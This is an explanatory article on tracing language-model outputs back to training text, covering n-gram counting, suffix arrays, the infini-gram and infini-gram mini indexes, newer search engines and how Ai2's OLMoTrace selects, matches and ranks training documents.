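# Tracing language model behavior back to pretraining text with large n-gram indexes

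## What it means to trace an output to training text

Tracing a language model's output to its training text means working out which training documents account for something the model wrote. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text so far, using a collection of documents too large for anyone to read. A few developers publish their collections, and free tools now let anyone search these for a phrase in a fraction of a second. Researchers use these tools, along with slower statistical methods and retraining, to study where a model learned a fact, a turn of phrase, a way of describing itself or an unwanted behavior.

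Most chatbot users have seen some version of the sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings." A model might produce it because the developer wrote practice dialogues in which the assistant gives exactly this reply. The sentence might also have appeared in the training data on web pages where people had pasted their conversations with older chatbots. Or perhaps no document contains the whole sentence, and the model assembled it from pieces. All of these explanations could be partly true at once, and distinguishing them requires some terms.

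### Tokens, n-grams and the corpus

A program called a tokenizer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. Without its full stop, the example might be split into twelve tokens: As, an, AI, language, model, the comma, I, don, the apostrophe, t, have, feelings. Other tokenizers split text differently, so token counts vary. Infini-gram's *API Endpoint* documentation page lists one sample of 13 million documents at 9.2 billion tokens with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 model, and at 8.0 billion with that of OLMo, a family of open models.

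An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. In the tokenization above, "As an AI language model" is a 5-gram. The full sentence contains eight 5-grams, and 78 n-grams of all lengths from one to twelve tokens. The corpus, D, is all the text a model trains on, and the basic quantity in any search is cnt(w | D), the number of times the n-gram w appears in D.

Counts of this kind once were the language model. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, give the classical formula, in which the probability of a token is a ratio of two counts. For the last word of the example, with a context of four tokens, it reads:

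P(feelings | don't have) = cnt(don't have feelings | D) / cnt(don't have | D)

Tracing an n-gram model's predictions to its training text is trivial, because every prediction is a ratio of counts and every count comes from specific places in the corpus. Training a neural network instead adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in a long series of small steps. This process leaves no record of what each document contributed.

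### The stages of training

Most developers train language models in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus. Mid-training continues this on a smaller, more selective mix. Post-training turns the model into an assistant, using example dialogues, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems whose answers a program can check. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the training data at each stage for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter assistant from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The token counts use the Llama 2 tokenizer, and the mid-training row excludes sources already in the pretraining data.

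| Stage | Documents | Tokens | Share of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion | 99.2% |
| Mid-training | 81 million | 34 billion | 0.7% |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion | 0.03% |
| Total | 3,164 million | 4,611 billion | |

If the developer taught the assistant how to talk about itself through practice dialogues, the relevant text is in a part of the corpus that makes up about one token in 2,900. Someone who searched only the pretraining data would cover nearly all of the corpus and could still miss that text.

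The training stages also overlap in the kinds of text they use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ai2 deliberately put instructions and written-out reasoning into the mid-training data of its next model family, to prepare the model for post-training. *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (Liu, 2025) notes that some developers now mix question-and-answer text and machine-written text into pretraining as well. An assistant's manner of speaking can therefore come from any stage, and researchers have to determine which one case by case.

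### Three questions in one

"Where did this sentence come from?" can mean three things, and each needs its own method.

Tracing an output to training text can mean finding where its words occur in the corpus. A search engine does this by listing and counting the documents that contain them, and suffix arrays, which are sorted lists of every position in the text, make the search fast. Liu, Blanton and colleagues put this text-matching view into practice with OLMoTrace, a system that highlights the stretches of a response that occur word for word in the training data. They describe verbatim matching as "the most direct connection between LM outputs and the training data". They rely on the heuristic that documents which share wording with an output are likely to have influenced it, but they warn readers not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output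 is true.

Tracing an output can also mean finding which documents moved the model's parameters toward producing it. Influence functions estimate this from the model's gradients, the directions in which each document pushes the parameters during training. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in 2017. A document can count as a source in this sense even if it shares no words with the output. Koh has also worked on text matching, as a co-author of OLMoTrace. Part of the disagreement over which approach to use is about computation, since Liu and colleagues judge influence functions intractable for trillions of tokens. Influence can also be traced to a kind of text instead of a particular page. In August 2026, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* described work by Glenn Matlin and a co-author, who traced social reasoning in Olmo models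 to training data. They found that dialogue-rich writing about people had an outsized influence, which would be hard to discover by searching for a phrase.

Finally, tracing an output to a text can mean finding out what the model would do if the text had been absent. To test this, researchers train models on corpora that differ in a known way and compare how the models behave. Those who favor this view hold that a text is a source of a behavior only if adding or removing the text changes the behavior. This standard is the most demanding and the most expensive. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which they price at $2.75 million. That is too much to spend again to learn the effect of one web page, so researchers train small models instead, remove whole categories of text at once, or change only a late stage of training. In September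 2026, Ai2 described an example of late-stage work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which had traced unwanted behavior to individual examples in the preference data (pairs of better and worse answers) and then tested targeted fixes. These tests go beyond finding suspicious examples, because a fix can fail.

The three questions can have three different answers for the same sentence. Suppose that a search finds 50,000 documents containing "As an AI language model". Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, because the model would learn the same thing from the other 49,999. Now suppose that one practice dialogue has the assistant reply "I'm a program, so emotions aren't something I experience." A search for the example sentence would miss this dialogue because the two share no useful run of tokens, yet the dialogue may have done more than most of the 50,000 documents to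 make the model deny having feelings. If a developer deleted every document with the familiar phrase and trained again, the new model might still deny having feelings, but in different words. The disposition, meaning the tendency to behave in a certain way across many prompts, would remain. People who care about safety usually want to explain the disposition, but there is no obvious string to search for.

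### Models with published training text

All three methods need the training text, which most developers do not publish. Liu sorts models into three tiers. Developers of proprietary models offer access only through a website or a programming interface. Developers of open-weight models release the parameters, so anyone can run the model, but not the training data. Only developers of fully open models release the parameters, the data, the recipe and the code. Liu, Blanton and colleagues note that OLMoTrace suits any model whose provider holds the full training data, so a closed laboratory could trace its own assistant's outputs, but outsiders could not check the results.

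For closed models the nearest substitute is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies the vast majority of the text in most open pretraining corpora. By Liu's count it contains about a petabyte of text. A match in Common Crawl shows that a sentence was on the public web, but not that a particular company trained on that page. Companies also get text from their own crawlers and from scanning printed books.

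Hidden training data can mislead researchers. Ettinger and colleagues point to experiments in which models improved on mathematics tests about as much after reinforcement learning with spurious rewards as with correct ones. Possibly the test problems were already in the models' mid-training data, and the reinforcement learning brought out memorized answers. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check this when only a model's weights are public.

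The oldest pairing of model and corpus still in wide use is Pythia with the Pile. The research group EleutherAI made both, and released Pythia in 2023 in several sizes, with many saved checkpoints. The Pile's training portion holds 211 million documents and 383 billion tokens as counted by the Llama 2 tokenizer, which is small enough for a university laboratory to index. But Pythia is dated, and its largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*.

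Ai2's own series of corpora begins with Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models, and continues through the mixes in the table above to Dolma 3, which Ai2 (2025) released in full with Olmo 3 in November 2025. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and its post-training data, Dolci, is also public. Ai2 published both the pool of cleaned source text, about 9 trillion tokens for pretraining, and the mix drawn from it. The mix is the relevant version for tracing because the models trained on it, and it may include some documents from the pool more than once.

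As of December 2026, several other fully open model families are available. Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement names Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus as peers, and the technical report adds K2-V2, from the LLM360 project. Kilaru and Hall (2025) explain in *Stanford's Marin foundation model* that Marin publishes its experiments and training logs along with its data, and Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes how the project scaled up to 32 billion parameters. Apertus has reached version 1.5, at least in the 8-billion-parameter size listed in Public AI's *Available Models*. Ai2 is preparing another generation of Olmo, and Wiggers (2026) presents its training software in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*. Ai2 designed the software for models of up to the trillion-parameter range.

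The newest release is Olmicro, which Ai2 published on November 30, 2026 as a successor to Pythia. It consists of five base models (models without post-training) with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining the smallest takes about a day on a single machine with eight GPUs, so groups that could never repeat a run the size of Olmo 3 can do retraining experiments. Ai2 also suggests a variant that needs less compute, in which researchers start from a saved checkpoint and change the training recipe from there. Findings from a model of 275 million parameters may not hold for one a hundred times larger.

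A published corpus can be searched only after someone builds and hosts an index of it, and the index has to match the model being studied. The public infini-gram service covers the Pile, Dolma, RedPajama (1.4 trillion tokens) and C4 (198 billion tokens). A sister service, documented in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, adds DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of nearly 3 billion documents, and a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025. It is easy to pick the wrong index. For example, C4 comes from a web crawl of April 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, so a count of "As an AI language model" in C4 would reveal very little about why a model from 2025 uses the phrase.

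### Tracing afterwards and looking things up beforehand

Many chatbots show links next to their answers, and these look much like tracing results. Most come from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search engine fetches documents relevant to the user's question, the software adds them to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer. Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews work this way. OLMoTrace searches the training data only after the model has finished its response, so what it finds cannot change that response.

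A link to a retrieved page therefore points to text that the chatbot could read as it wrote but that may never have been part of its training, whereas a link from OLMoTrace points to a training document that the model could not access when it answered. The remark about feelings calls for the second kind of link, since an assistant does not normally search the web before saying such a thing. Retrieval also makes tracing harder, because a phrase in the answer may come from a page the chatbot has just read, even if the same phrase occurs a thousand times in the training data.

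Some tools fall between the two. Liu and colleagues mention research in which developers train a model to cite its own pretraining documents, but this changes the model whose behavior one wants to explain. They also discuss the "double-check" feature in Google's Gemini app, which compares parts of an answer with Google Search results after the answer is written. Google updates those results continually, and they are not the text Gemini learned from, so a match does not show where the answer came from.

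## How a suffix array makes trillions of tokens searchable

The simplest way to find a phrase in a corpus is to read the whole corpus for each query. At two bytes per token, the 1.4 trillion tokens of RedPajama fill 2.8 terabytes (TB). The solid-state drives used for search experiments in *Cascade* (Khan, 2026) read 6.7 gigabytes per second, so one pass would take about seven minutes. A researcher could wait that long for one phrase, but a 100-token reply contains 5,050 spans, and nobody knows in advance which of them are in the corpus.

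Builders of classical n-gram models counted every distinct n-gram in the corpus beforehand and stored the counts in a table. Liu and colleagues estimate that a 5-gram table for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 TB, ten times the size of the text, and table size grows almost exponentially with n. Most builders therefore stopped at five tokens and dropped the rare n-grams, which makes the tables nearly useless for tracing because the interesting phrases are long and rare. A table covering every n is impractical because a document of m tokens contains about m²/2 n-grams, most of them long and unique. Liu and colleagues use this to estimate that the four corpora they indexed, with 5 trillion tokens in 6 billion documents, contain at least 2 quadrillion distinct n-grams.

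### Sorting positions instead of phrases

A suffix of a text is the stretch from some position to the end, so every n-gram in the text is the beginning of a suffix. A text of N tokens has only N suffixes, however long the n-grams are. A suffix array, which Manber and Myers introduced in 1990, lists the starting positions of the N suffixes in alphabetical order of the suffixes.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with the string aabaca, in which each letter stands for a token. Counting positions from 0, the suffixes are aabaca (position 0), abaca (1), baca (2), aca (3), ca (4) and a (5). Sorting them gives:

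| Rank | Starting position | Suffix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | a |
| 1 | 0 | aabaca |
| 2 | 1 | abaca |
| 3 | 3 | aca |
| 4 | 2 | baca |
| 5 | 4 | ca |

The suffix array is the middle column: 5, 0, 1, 3, 2, 4. The computer does not need to store the right-hand column, because it can read each suffix from the text, starting at the listed position.

All suffixes that begin with the same n-gram are next to each other in this order, so counting an n-gram only requires finding its first and last match. For "a", the first match is at rank 0 and the last at rank 3, so it occurs 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 times. For "ab", rank 2 is both the first and the last match, so the count is 1. Dividing the count of "ab" by the count of "a" gives the classical estimate that "b" follows "a" with probability 1/4. The array also gives the positions of "a" in the text, which are 5, 0, 1 and 3.

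A program finds the first match by binary search over the sorted suffixes. To find "ab", it might start at rank 3. The suffix there begins with "ac", which comes after "ab", so the first match must be earlier. Rank 1 begins with "aa", which is too early. That leaves rank 2, which begins with "ab". A similar search finds the last match. Each comparison halves the number of candidates, so a search through N suffixes takes about log₂ N comparisons. For 500 billion tokens, that is about 39 comparisons, and a corpus twice as large would need one more.

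### Infini-gram's index

Infini-gram applies this to real corpora with two main files. The token array stores the text at two bytes per token, enough for a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens. A reserved two-byte value marks the start of each document. The suffix array stores one five-byte pointer per token. Five bytes can address about 1.1 trillion byte positions, or 550 billion tokens. Together the files take 7 bytes per token, 3.5 times the size of the tokenized text. The RedPajama index takes about 10 TB, roughly a third of the size of the 5-gram table, and covers n-grams of every length. At 7 bytes per token, an index of the 4.6 trillion training tokens of OLMo 2 32B Instruct would take about 32 TB.

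While sorting a suffix array, the program constantly jumps around in the text, so the text has to fit in the machine's working memory. Liu and colleagues therefore split large corpora into shards of at most about 500 billion tokens and build a separate suffix array for each one. A corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens needs ten shards. Finding the first and last match in all ten takes about 780 comparisons, which can run in parallel across shards, and the total count is the sum of the shards' counts. A researcher who deletes some documents from a corpus can index only the deleted ones and subtract their counts from the old totals, without sorting everything again.

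Building the RedPajama index took about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. Searching needs far less hardware, because the files stay on disk and the program reads only the parts it needs. The slow part is waiting for the disk, since each comparison involves two reads, one to fetch a pointer and another to fetch the text at that position, which may be anywhere in the file. Requesting likely locations ahead of time makes infini-gram about five times faster. Query length hardly matters, because a disk delivers about 4,000 bytes at a time, enough for some 2,000 tokens. On a machine with eight cores and no GPU, Liu and colleagues found that counting an n-gram in RedPajama took an average of 19 milliseconds, whether it had five tokens or 1,000.

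Each suffix array entry from the first match to the last points to one occurrence. To find the document containing it, the system runs a binary search on a small additional file that lists where each document begins. Other files store the document's source and web address.

### The ∞-gram estimate

With a suffix array, a language model built on counts does not have to fix n in advance. Liu and colleagues define the ∞-gram (infinity-gram) model, which always uses the longest context that occurs in the corpus. For the i-th token of a text, wᵢ, the estimate is

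P∞(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) = cnt(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁ wᵢ | D) / cnt(wᵢ₋ₙ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁ | D)

where

n = max{ k between 1 and i : cnt(wᵢ₋ₖ₊₁ … wᵢ₋₁ | D) > 0 }

The model starts with all the preceding text and drops tokens from the front until what remains occurs in the corpus. It then finds which tokens follow those occurrences. The effective n is the number of remaining tokens plus one.

Shortening the context this way is called backoff, and the exact rule affects the probabilities. Suppose the corpus is "aabaca" and the text so far is "cab". The corpus does not contain "cab", but it contains "ab" once, followed by "a". The ∞-gram model stops there, with n = 3, and gives "a" a probability of 1 and "b" and "c" a probability of 0. Classical backoff keeps shortening the context for any next token with a count of zero. For "b" and "c", it would end up using the frequency of each letter in the corpus, which is 1/6.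 The probabilities would then add up to 4/3, so classical models need a further correction. The ∞-gram model does not, because it shortens the context only until it finds a match in the corpus, then uses that same context for every candidate.

The program can find the longest matching context without testing every length, because if the last twelve tokens occur together in the corpus, so do the last eleven. It can double the length until the search fails and then narrow down the exact limit. When it works through a text token by token, it can save more time because the effective n grows by at most one at each step.

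A single unseen continuation gets a probability of zero, so the ∞-gram model is a poor language model by itself. Liu and colleagues average its estimates with those of a neural model:

P(w) = λ P∞(w) + (1 − λ) P_neural(w)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The combination predicts existing text better than the neural model alone, even with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. In preliminary tests, though, it was not useful for writing new text and sometimes did harm, since the ∞-gram part occasionally proposes an irrelevant word and the text then drifts off. The ∞-gram model is, however, as easy to trace as any other n-gram model.

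Infini-gram offers six types of query. The latencies are averages on RedPajama.

| Query | Result | Latency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count | Number of occurrences of an n-gram | 9 ms for one token, 18–20 ms for 2 to 1,000 tokens |
| 5-gram probability | Probability of one given next token | 30 ms |
| 5-gram distribution | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | 39 ms |
| ∞-gram probability | Probability of one given next token | 135 ms, or 20 ms per token in running text |
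| ∞-gram distribution | Probabilities of all possible next tokens | 180 ms |
| Document search | Documents with an n-gram, or a combination of n-grams joined by AND and OR | under 200 ms |

Document search helps with questions about self-descriptions. A researcher could search for documents that contain "language model" and either "feelings" or "emotions", which would find some paraphrases that a search for one fixed sentence misses. OLMoTrace also relies on this kind of index.

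### The FM-index and infini-gram mini

Pointers take up five of the seven bytes infini-gram stores per token. The FM-index, which Ferragina and Manzini described in 2000, removes most of them and also compresses the text. Biologists have long used it to search DNA sequences. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied it to web-scale text in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*.

The first ingredient is a rearrangement of the text called the Burrows–Wheeler transform. To compute it for "banana", we add an end marker, $, that sorts before every letter. We then sort the suffixes as before and write down the symbol right before each one. The suffix that is the whole string has nothing before it, so we write $ for it.

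| Rank | Starting position | Suffix | Preceding symbol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | $ | a |
| 1 | 5 | a$ | n |
| 2 | 3 | ana$ | n |
| 3 | 1 | anana$ | b |
| 4 | 0 | banana$ | $ |
| 5 | 4 | na$ | a |
| 6 | 2 | nana$ | a |

Read from top to bottom, the last column is annb$aa, and this is the transform. It contains the same symbols as the original and can be turned back into it. What it adds is a way to search from the end of a phrase to its beginning. The search needs two numbers. C(c) is the number of symbols in the string that sort before c, so C(a) = 1, C(b) = 4 and C(n) = 5. The other number, rank(c, k), says how often c occurs among the first k symbols of the transform. If the matches so far occupy the ranks from lo up to but not including hi, then the matches with c added in front occupy the ranks between

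new lo = C(c) + rank(c, lo)
new hi = C(c) + rank(c, hi)

Xu and colleagues demonstrate the search with the string "ana", which the program reads from right to left:

| Symbol added | Matched so far | lo | hi | Suffixes in the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | nothing | 0 | 7 | all seven |
| a | a | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | a$, ana$, anana$ |
| n | na | 5 + 0 = 5 | 5 + 2 = 7 | na$, nana$ |
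| a | ana | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 3 = 4 | ana$, anana$ |

The count is hi − lo = 2. The program gets this count without comparing the query with the text or reading a pointer. The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the size of the corpus.

The index still needs pointers to locate the matches, but a sample of them is enough. Suppose it keeps only the pointers at ranks 0, 3 and 6 of the table. The two matches for "ana" are at ranks 2 and 3. Rank 3 has a pointer, to position 1. Rank 2 has none, so the program moves back one symbol in the text. That symbol is n, and the suffix that starts there has rank C(n) + rank(n, 2) = 5 + 1 = 6. Rank 6 has a pointer, to position 2, so the match begins one place later, at position 3. Infini-gram mini keeps one pointer in 32, so it may need up to 32 such steps to locate a match.

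The index stores the transform instead of an ordinary copy of the text. It uses a Huffman-shaped wavelet tree, which gives frequent characters shorter codes and can compute rank(c, k) quickly. The tree takes about 2.1 bits per character instead of the usual 8, or 26% of the original size. The sampled pointers and a second sample that the program uses to rebuild passages bring the total to 44%.

Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to index 45.6 TB of text in 20.1 TB of storage. Indexing that much text would take one machine with 128 processor cores about 50 days, or 75 such machines 19 hours. They estimate that the full petabyte of Common Crawl would need 1,200 machine-days. At the same ratio of index to text, its index would take up about 440 TB. Previous software was too slow to index text at this scale. On an 8.7 GB test file, the standard library for FM-indexes took 5,847 seconds and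 infini-gram mini took 324.

The paper also says that the index is only 7% of the size of a standard suffix array index. That standard index covers single characters and takes one byte of text and five bytes of pointer for each. The saving over infini-gram is smaller, because infini-gram has one pointer per token and a token usually covers several characters. The Pile's training text has 383 billion tokens, so it needs about 2.7 TB in infini-gram at 7 bytes per token. It takes 0.59 TB in infini-gram mini, or 22% as much.

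The price of the smaller index is slower searching. Xu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used different hardware, but the differences for the Pile are too large for that to explain:

| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting a short phrase | 13–14 ms | 0.1 s for 10 characters, 0.4 s for 50 |
| Counting a long passage | 14 ms for 1,000 tokens | 4.8 s for 1,000 characters |
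| Retrieving 3,000 characters of a document | milliseconds | 1.9 s |
| Finding documents that contain two given phrases | supported | impractical |

Searches take longer in larger corpora because they have more shards. The sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings." has 47 characters, and counting a string of 50 characters in DCLM-baseline takes 1.7 seconds. That is fast enough for one sentence, but the time adds up when a program has to check every span of a response. The restriction on searching for two phrases together is more serious for research. To find documents that contain both "language model" and "feelings", the program would have to convert every match for each phrase into a position, and common words have millions of matches.

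Apart from its size, Infini-gram mini has the practical advantage of indexing the raw bytes of the text, so the same index serves models with different tokenizers. Liu and colleagues had to build separate indexes for GPT-2 and Llama 2. Counts from the two systems are not interchangeable, because a search for the characters "feeling" also matches "feelings", which a search by tokens may not. Both systems are case-sensitive, so a search for "as an AI" misses "As an AI".

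### Earlier and newer engines

Infini-gram's code for building suffix arrays came from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021), a project to find passages that occur more than once in a corpus. If a passage occurs twice, the suffixes that start at each copy begin with the same text, so sorting puts them next to each other in the suffix array. One pass that compares each entry with the next therefore finds every repeat. Lee and colleagues counted only repeats of at least 50 tokens and found that they made up 7.18% of the tokens in C4. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times. Models trained without the repeated text copied memorized passages about a tenth as often as models trained with it.

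Researchers studying memorization soon used the same structure to check models' outputs. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2023) searched suffix arrays of training data to establish which stretches of generated text were copies. *Koala* (Vu, He et al., 2023) put a compressed index online for the public part of the training data of OPT, a model from Meta. Like infini-gram mini, it used an FM-index, but its files were about as large as the text, at 106 gigabytes for 123 gigabytes of web pages and 358 gigabytes for 345 gigabytes of Reddit posts. Its web page offered live searches of one small corpus of books, and users who wanted to search everything had to submit a form and wait for the results.

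The newest engines are mostly designed for speed. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) reduces exact search to a single disk read. It keeps a thinned-out copy of the sorted list in memory, uses it to find which block of the full list must contain the match, and reads only that block from disk. In tests on FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, it answered 95% of queries of up to ten tokens within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram. Its index takes 21.6 TB, compared with 9.9 TB for infini-gram, because the sorted list has to contain the text of each entry, up to a fixed maximum query length. The system is mainly meant for inexact matching, which needs many exact lookups per query.

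*Infini-News* (2026) describes an infini-gram mini index of 1.36 billion news articles from Common Crawl, divided by year, with a median search time of under ten milliseconds. This is much faster than Xu and colleagues report. Part of the difference may be that the test repeated each query ten times, and the data for a repeated query can already be in memory. Yoneda and colleagues measured infini-gram mini on 273 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and found that the slowest 5% of queries took more than 150 milliseconds.

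Khan's Cascade, from October 2026, speeds up construction by sorting on a GPU. It first sorts all positions by the next 16 tokens, then breaks the remaining ties by comparing longer sequences, without rereading the text. It finds the order by 32 tokens by combining each position's rank with the rank of the position 16 tokens later, and continues in the same way to 64 tokens, 128 and so on. The amount of work depends on how repetitive the corpus is. After the first sort, 12% of the positions in C4 were still tied, compared with 77% in a collection of computer code. The existing method of sharing ranks between distant parts of the corpus requires a huge table in memory. Cascade instead sends each rank directly to the one place where it is used, so the corpus can be much larger than the GPU's memory.

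On the same server, Cascade indexed C4 in 23 minutes, compared with 104 for infini-gram's software, and the Pile in 37 minutes, compared with 134. Khan also notes that infini-gram's software compares only the first 50,000 tokens when it merges sorted blocks, so it may misorder positions where the text matches for longer than that. The Pile, for example, contains a repeated passage of 2.2 million tokens. Such errors should not affect tracing, since all matches for a query shorter than 50,000 tokens are still side by side, and the two programs returned identical counts in all of Khan's tests.

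At the speeds Khan measured on C4, indexing 4.6 trillion tokens would take about 9 hours with Cascade and 40 with infini-gram's software. That would make it practical to index every new version of a training mix, not only the final one. But a server with one terabyte of memory can handle about 420 billion tokens at a time, so the corpus would still need eleven shards.

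## OLMoTrace: finding a response's exact matches in the training data

Infini-gram looks up a phrase a researcher has already chosen. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 launched in April 2025, takes a model's whole response and selects which phrases to look up. In the Ai2 Playground, the institute's public chat site, a user asks an OLMo model a question and clicks "Show OLMoTrace" below the answer. A few seconds later, OLMoTrace highlights parts of the answer, and a panel lists training documents that contain them word for word. Clicking a highlight narrows the list to the documents that match it. For most web documents, the user can also see a longer excerpt and the address of the original page.

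Liu and colleagues favor exact matching partly because it covers everything the model trained on, from web pages to preference data, while nobody had scaled influence functions to trillions of tokens. The search also finishes while the user waits, and it returns ordinary text, which people can judge without knowing anything about neural networks. Jiacheng Liu, the lead researcher, told the technology news site VentureBeat that the confidence scores models give for their own answers are usually inflated. A match does not depend on those scores, and a second person can check whether the words are in the training data. Readers cannot check an influence score this way and have to trust the estimate.

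### One search from each position

OLMoTrace first finds the response's maximal matching spans. A span of consecutive tokens qualifies as a match if it occurs at least once in the training data, begins and ends with whole words, and contains no period or line break except at its end. It is maximal if it isn't part of a longer qualifying span. For example, if "As an AI language model, I don't have feelings" qualifies, the shorter "I don't have feelings" within it isn't counted separately. Because a match can't continue past a period, a paragraph copied from a web page shows up as several separate matches.

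A response of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's tests, contains 105,111 spans. If two matches start at the same token, the longer one contains the shorter, so at most one maximal span can start at each token. The program therefore only needs the longest match from each of the 458 positions. It could find each match by trying longer and longer phrases until one is missing from the corpus, but Liu and colleagues found a way to do it with a single search.

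The program searches the suffix array for the rest of the response, from the current position to the end. The corpus almost never contains all of that text, so the search usually ends at the gap in the sorted list where the text would have been. The longest match is always at the beginning of one of the two suffixes next to this gap. Suppose the longest match is twelve tokens long. Sorting puts all the suffixes that begin with those twelve tokens in one block, and the missing text begins with the same tokens, so its gap must be inside the block or at one end of it. At least one suffix next to the gap therefore begins with those tokens. The program compares both suffixes with the response, token by token, and takes the longer match.

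In sorted order, the suffixes of the earlier example corpus, aabaca, are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Suppose a model writes abab.

| Text searched for | Neighbors of the gap | Longest match | Maximal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| abab | aabaca and abaca | aba | yes |
| bab | aca and baca | ba | no, aba contains it |
| ab | none, the text is in the corpus | ab | yes |
| b | none, the text is in the corpus | b | no, the second ab contains it |

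The program removes non-maximal matches in one pass from left to right, keeping a match only if it ends later than every match before it.

With real text, the program also shortens each match until it satisfies the rules about whole words and periods. Ai2 divides the training data into twelve shards, so the program searches all twelve and uses the longest result. A second search then locates every copy of the match. This adds little time because it mostly reads data that the first search has just loaded from disk.

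Searching twelve shards takes about 960 disk reads per token, because each shard needs about 40 steps with two reads each. Ai2's disks can deliver 80,000 reads per second, so 458 tokens should take about 5.5 seconds. The measured average over 98 conversations was 4.46 seconds, including the time to fetch the documents. The program skips tokens that do not begin a word, which may explain why it was faster than the estimate. It ran on a rented machine with 64 virtual processor cores, 40 TB of solid-state storage and no GPU. Liu and colleagues turned off infini-gram's advance disk requests because the extra reads would slow down the hundreds of searches running at once.

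### Choosing what to show

Most maximal spans are of no interest, since any English text contains phrases like "one of the most". OLMoTrace ranks the spans by their span unigram probability, which is the product of the frequencies of their tokens:

P(t₁ … tₘ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(tₘ)

Here p(t) is the share of all training tokens that are the token t. Both length and rare words make the product smaller. Ten tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus give 10⁻²⁰, while five tokens that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻²⁵, so the shorter phrase ranks as more distinctive. For a response of L tokens, the system keeps the K spans with the lowest values, where

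K = ⌈0.05 × L⌉

For a 458-token response, 5% of the token count is 22.9, so OLMoTrace keeps 23 spans. Liu reports that the kept spans averaged 10.4 tokens in Ai2's tests. At that length, 23 spans cover at most about 240 tokens, or about half of the response.

This quota depends on the length of the response, not on how much of it the model copied. A highly original response of 458 tokens will almost certainly have 23 maximal matches, and so will still get 23 highlighted spans. Text without a highlight may also be in the training data, since the system discards all matches outside the quota. Missing highlights therefore cannot be used to spot hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), although HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*, a guide from a university in Hong Kong, recommends the tool for this on the grounds that it flags text without matches.

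The system then retrieves up to ten snippets of 80 tokens for each kept span, or at most 230 snippets for this response. Most maximal spans occur no more than ten times in the training data. For the others, the system picks ten occurrences at random, so it can miss the most interesting ones. Suppose "As an AI language model" appears in 50,000 web documents and one practice dialogue. The dialogue then has about a one in 5,000 chance of being among the ten. Liu and colleagues contrast OLMoTrace with commercial search engines, which may leave out results to save time or make money. But OLMoTrace users also see only a selection.

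Liu found that 96.7% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining data, 0.9% from mid-training data and 2.4% from post-training data. The post-training figure is about 70 times that data's share of all tokens, so the assistant's wording evidently overlaps much more with the practice dialogues and preference data than their size would suggest. The proportions depend heavily on the topic, and Liu expects more post-training matches for mathematics.

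Next, the system merges overlapping spans into one highlight, and snippets from the same document into one entry. In the small example above, the matches aba and ab overlap, so the user would see a single highlight on abab, a string that the corpus does not contain. In real responses too, the parts of one highlight may come from different documents, according to *Major AI transparency breakthrough*, an article from the day of the launch. Users therefore have to open the documents to find out whether a long highlight is one copied passage.

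Finally, the system ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt plus the whole response. The system measures rarity only within the retrieved documents, so the calculation is quick. This ranking favors documents about the same topic as the conversation over documents that happen to share one phrase with it.

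Longer responses produce higher BM25 scores, up to about 0.18 points per character, so OLMoTrace divides each score by the maximum for the response's length. It labels a document highly relevant if the result is at least 0.7, and moderately relevant if it is between 0.5 and 0.7. For a 2,000-character response, the maximum is 360 points and the threshold for high relevance is 252. In Ai2's tests, 14% of the documents met the threshold for high relevance. Each highlight gets the color of its most relevant document.

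### How relevant the documents are

Liu and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked documents were on topic, using the same 98 conversations from internal use of the Playground. One human expert rated the top five documents for each conversation from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a text about heart attack symptoms would get 0, a text about cancer in general 1, a text about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and a text about a symptom specific to breast cancer 3. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the same documents. The two sets of ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both sets put the documents in the same order. The researchers considered this agreement close enough to use GPT-4o's ratings to guide further improvements.

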